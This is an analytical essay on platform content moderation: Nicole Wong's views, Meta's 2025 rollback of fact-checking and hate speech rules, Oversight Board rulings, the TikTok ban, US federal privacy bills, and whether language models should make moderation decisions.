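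In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that users should be able to contest moderation decisions, and that a language model cannot take responsibility for the ones it makes. They conclude that it should only assist people or supplement their deliberation. This argument does not depend on the model's accuracy.

This argument does not quite establish that a person must decide first. A company can take responsibility for its software, as it does for its contractors, and can let users appeal to a human. A contractor with 30 seconds to decide hardly weighs the moral question either.

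Neumann and colleagues have a better argument, which is that volunteer moderators learn about their community by applying its rules and use what they learn to revise them. If a model takes over, moderators lose that knowledge and may start to write rules to suit the model. This gives Wong's word "wrestle" a practical meaning, because YouTube's exceptions for violent videos came from people who faced cases the rules had not anticipated. Once they had decided to keep the video of Hussein's execution, software could have recognised further copies without making a new moral choice.

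*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of current methods, describes a division of labour closer to this than Stamos's. Models handle easy cases. When a case involves contested values, cultural context or unclear intent, they provide reasons and cite relevant parts of the policy, and a human expert decides. A person would therefore review the Egyptian video even if the software classified it as violent with high confidence. This works only if someone can identify the hard cases reliably, and a company that uses a model to identify them has already delegated part of the decision.

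### One decider, many deciders and the law

Wong did not think putting a human in charge was enough. When Douek raised the problem of who gets to be the Decider, Wong called it "totally a fair question". She did not think people wanted one person, such as Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey, to decide everything on a platform, but she was "not sure the answer is that it has to be many".

She suggested that there could instead be many venues with different rules. Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, and Twitter could each suit their own users. She thought the largest platforms would always fail because they were trying to please such a varied audience. This fits her view of platforms as private parks, but Stamos described a problem with it. Groups were radicalising themselves on smaller platforms and then presenting milder positions on the big ones, so the effects of speech can spread between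 platforms even when their rules differ.

When Douek said that good regulatory reform was long overdue, Wong agreed that it should ideally have come a decade earlier, but said "the second-best time is tomorrow". In 2016 she had said that nobody knew what to regulate or how. She now wanted lawmakers to act, though she did not tell Douek what the law should say. She also doubted that legislators cared much about a platform's content until it offended them or their constituents. Florida and Texas had already passed laws that, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, significantly limited companies' ability to moderate. Those laws put public duties on private platforms, an approach Wong had questioned.

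## Platform owners, privacy law and generative AI, 2024 to 2026

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, would loosen its hate speech rules, stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely less on software to find violations. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, reported that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst.

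Kara Swisher then hosted Wong on her podcast, *On with Kara Swisher*, with two other people who had shaped the early rules of social media. Del Harvey had run trust and safety (preventing and handling abuse) at Twitter. Dave Willner had led content policy at Facebook and later trust and safety at OpenAI. MediaWell, a site that collects research and news on media and politics, dates the episode to 27 January 2025. The transcript does not label the speakers, so Harvey's or Willner's remarks are easy to mistake for Wong's.

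### Moderation changes as design changes

Wong saw Meta's announcement as a set of design decisions. In 2018 she had told Swisher that social networks aimed for personalisation, engagement and speed. She now argued that Meta was loosening restraints on all three.

The end of fact-checking fits this reading well. Under the old programme, Meta often showed a post to fewer people once a fact-checker had rated it false. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users write and rate corrections. Meta said in March 2025 that a note would not reduce a post's reach.

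As an invented example, suppose a false rumour would reach 10,000 people if nobody intervened. A fact-checker rates it false after 2,000 people have seen it, and the company cuts its remaining reach by 80%. Another 1,600 people see it, making 3,600 in all. If the rumour gets a note instead, it can still reach all 10,000, but the later viewers see a correction beside it. The author may say the same thing under both systems, but the service spreads it less widely under the first.

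Meta also said it would recommend more political posts based on what each user had liked or viewed, which is personalisation in Wong's sense. Her argument applies less well to the looser hate speech rules, which would change what people may say even on a service that showed posts in the order they arrived.

### The case that the old rules imposed progressive values

The drawback of fact-checking is that when the fact-checker is wrong, a true post would also lose 64% of its audience. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, argues that Meta's mistakes of this kind leaned in one direction. He joined the company's content policy team in 2019 and now works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

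Inserra says a "decidedly progressive view" of speech and harm shaped many of the rules. In his best example, Facebook removed claims that the Covid-19 virus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory, treating them as dangerous misinformation while scientists were still debating the question. He stresses that this was a deliberate policy, not a reviewer's mistake. He also points out that over 90% of political donations from Meta employees in 2024 went to Democrats. That figure covers only the employees who donated and cannot show that politics decided any particular case.

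Inserra's argument about incentives is stronger. An employee who opposes a removal frustrates the colleagues and managers who influence reviews and promotions, while whole teams have the job of finding harmful speech. Rules could become stricter over time even if everyone tried to be fair. In 2018, Wong dismissed the charge of political bias partly because nobody at the companies had time to favour one side. That reason doesn't address Inserra's argument, since the bias he describes takes no extra time or deliberate effort.

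Inserra agrees with Wong that Meta may moderate as it sees fit, but they disagree about how it should use that freedom. He wants Meta to have an internal team that defends speech, to use warning screens more often in place of removals, and to give users more control over what their feeds contain. Warning screens are consistent with Wong's wish for more context. User control is harder to reconcile with her view, because a feed that gives people more of what they choose is also more personalised. Still, users who deliberately pick a setting have more say than users whose preferences a company infers from their clicks.

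Free speech groups also liked much of the announcement. FIRE, which campaigns against censorship, said the changes closely matched its own 2024 recommendations. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and noted reports that these included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules uniformly, not only to contentious topics in American politics. The reported censorship of LGBTQ+ content complicates Inserra's account, since a progressive bias would presumably have protected the people affected.

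### Harassment as suppression of speech

Wong defended moderation on free-expression grounds, arguing that harassment suppresses other people's speech. If a service leaves up abuse that drives someone away, that person can no longer speak there, even though no company or official removed anything they wrote. Her argument is about who actually gets to speak, not about the First Amendment.

Suppose five people on a town's discussion page harass others until 12 residents stop posting. If the moderators remove the five and the 12 return, the page gains seven speakers. But if the moderators use crude software that also removes ten residents who were merely rude about the mayor, they silence 15 people to bring back 12. Wong's argument supports moderation that is accurate enough to protect more speech than it removes. The number of speakers is not the only consideration, since the five did something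 wrong and the 12 did not, but accuracy matters whether or not wrongdoing is taken into account.

Decisions by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its handling of posts, show how hard it is to decide which posts to remove. *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* covers 11 cases, the first in which the Board responded to Meta's January changes. Two involved videos of transgender people, one being confronted for using a women's bathroom and the other winning a race. A majority of the Board let both posts stay up. The posts misgendered identifiable people, but the majority found that they dealt with matters of public concern, were not harassment, and did not create a likely and imminent risk of violence.

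The majority also thought the link between restricting the videos and preventing harm to transgender people was too weak. That test is hard for Wong's argument to meet, because people silenced by abuse leave little evidence, and their silence is difficult to trace to one post. A moderator who judges posts one at a time may miss the combined effect of hundreds.

The Board was stricter where it saw a danger of violence. It unanimously ordered the removal of three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024. A majority also ruled against two anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany, published before the European elections. In two other cases, Meta had plainly made mistakes. It had removed a drag artist's video because the artist used a slur about themselves, which its policy allowed, and its systems had failed to catch dehumanising speech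 about people with disabilities.

Among its 17 recommendations, the Board asked Meta to improve its enforcement against harassment, especially where the rules require targets to report it themselves. If Wong is right, that requirement is weak because people who have already left the service won't be there to report harassment.

The Oversight Board also asked whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects abroad, particularly in countries at war or in crisis. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States. Wong had likewise objected in 2018 to Facebook applying one set of rules everywhere.

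### Owners with bullhorns

Wong told Swisher that owners had turned platforms for communication into bullhorns. She objected to owners broadcasting their own messages on services that people use to talk to each other.

Meta's announcement is better evidence that an owner has power over a platform than that the owner uses it as a bullhorn. According to the Board, Meta announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and published nothing about any earlier study of their effects on human rights. Zuckerberg could change the rules for speech for users around the world after an American election, but the new rules let other people say more. Showing that an owner used a platform as a bullhorn would require evidence that the platform promoted the owner's views or held back those of opponents.

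The charge is also hard to reconcile with Wong's earlier description of platforms as private parks. If owners are free to choose what their parks are like, they may presumably use them to broadcast their own views. Her objection makes most sense as a criticism of how owners use a right she thinks they have. It also strengthens her case for building a public square, because people who dislike an owner's voice need somewhere else to go.

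### General rules or a ban on TikTok

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court upheld it ten days before the podcast appeared. Wong preferred rules that apply to every company over a ban on TikTok alone. The rules she argued for included a comprehensive federal privacy law, which would cover personal data across industries.

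An app's ownership is only part of the problem if the concern is that it collects too much data about Americans. An American rival can gather the same locations, contacts and viewing habits, then sell the data or use it to rank people. In the package that contained the TikTok law, Congress also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other named adversaries, but it left companies largely free to collect and use that data in the United States.

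Supporters of the ban also feared that the Chinese government could order ByteDance to hand over data or change what Americans saw. A privacy law that limited collection would leave less data to hand over, but it would not stop anyone from secretly adjusting a feed, and a company under orders from its own government might break the law anyway. A person could therefore consistently support both a ban and a privacy law. Wong's argument is strongest against treating a ban as a substitute for general rules.

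A privacy law would also address the design problem she had described since 2018, because personalised feeds and behavioural advertising depend on personal data. This connection is inferred from her statements, but it would explain why a First Amendment lawyer might prefer privacy law to rules about content. Naming a kind of law was a change from her uncertainty in 2016.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal privacy law. The main Republican proposal is the SECURE Data Act, which a House subcommittee discussed on 3 June 2026. According to Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), supporters said that 22 states already had privacy laws and that businesses struggled with the differences between them. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, presented the bill as a way to protect data without holding back innovation: "We're not competing with Europe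 to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies over consumers.

Much of the dispute is about whether federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which sets a minimum they can add to. In Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's consumer protection office objects that the bill would set a ceiling, preventing the state legislature from responding to new technologies with stronger protections.

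The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor can matter more than whether a national law exists. In a hypothetical case, a federal law lets companies sell people's location data unless they opt out, while one state requires companies to ask first. An app has 1,000 users in that state, of whom 50 would opt out and 300 would agree if asked. The company could sell data about 950 people under a ceiling, which overrides the state rule, but only 300 under a floor, which leaves it in place. The example's rules are not the bill's, but Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) shows that consent was under debate in June. The White House reviewers had noticed in 2014 that few people used the advertising industry's opt-out.

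Neither version of the consent rule would help the warehouse applicant in the earlier example, who needed a limit on how the employer could use her address. Wong's preference for a comprehensive law leaves these choices open.

Narrower bills have moved further. In late June the House passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold large technology companies accountable. In *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, a sign of interest in the subject but not of agreement.

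### What Wong has said about generative AI

Wong has said little on the public record about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. The panel's main answer on the subject came from Willner, who had worked on it directly at OpenAI, and his answer does not show what Wong thinks.

She had an obvious chance to discuss it in January 2025, when she was a visiting professor at Wellesley College's Albright Institute and held a public dialogue there with Bina Venkataraman, a Washington Post columnist. The institute's *2025 Wintersession Highlights* gives the dialogue's subject as "Shaping the Next Wave of Innovation and Disruption" but reports none of Wong's remarks. The wider programme included panels on AI and ethics, on security and on language learning. Wong also gave feedback on student projects, including one on intellectual property, AI and the arts in Germany.

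Wong also appeared at a 2024 summit on responsible AI run by Credo AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems. The summit was an invitation-only event for people putting responsible AI into practice. Credo AI's speaker page includes her biography but no statement from her.

In 2025 Wong, a member of the Mozilla Foundation's board for eight years, succeeded Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker as its chair. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, wrote in the announcement that Mozilla would develop "trustworthy, open source AI" and try to steer the technology and business models of the AI era in a better direction. By mid-2026 Wong also sat on the board of Mozilla.org, the non-profit that looks after the wider group's assets. A chair can support an organisation's general direction without agreeing with each of its positions, so Mozilla's statements on AI do not necessarily reflect her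 own views.

Wong's available statements on accountability, transparency and civil rights are about older technology. She worked on discrimination by data systems in 2014, asked for labels on bots in 2018, and repeatedly opposed leaving moral choices to machines. Each of these could apply to a chatbot or an image generator, and labels would be the simplest to carry over. But she has not published what she thinks the makers of generative AI owe the public, or what governments should require from them.

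Wong's 2024 summit biography said she helped fast-growing technology companies with international privacy, content and regulatory strategies. The Albright Institute's *Frontiers of Change* adds "AI governance" to that list, which shows that she now offers advice on the subject, but it does not describe that advice. The Mozilla Foundation's board page still left AI governance off the list in July 2026, and also listed her as an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

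Wong therefore earns money from companies whose regulation she discusses. Her Wellesley biography also lists Insight Partners, an investor in software companies, among the organisations she advises. Her clients' interests do not consistently favour or oppose regulation. A single national privacy standard could spare a growing company the cost of complying with 22 state laws, while strict limits on data could damage its business, and a ban on TikTok might remove a competitor. Readers have good reason to want to know who her clients are when she recommends a rule, though they can check her reasons without knowing.
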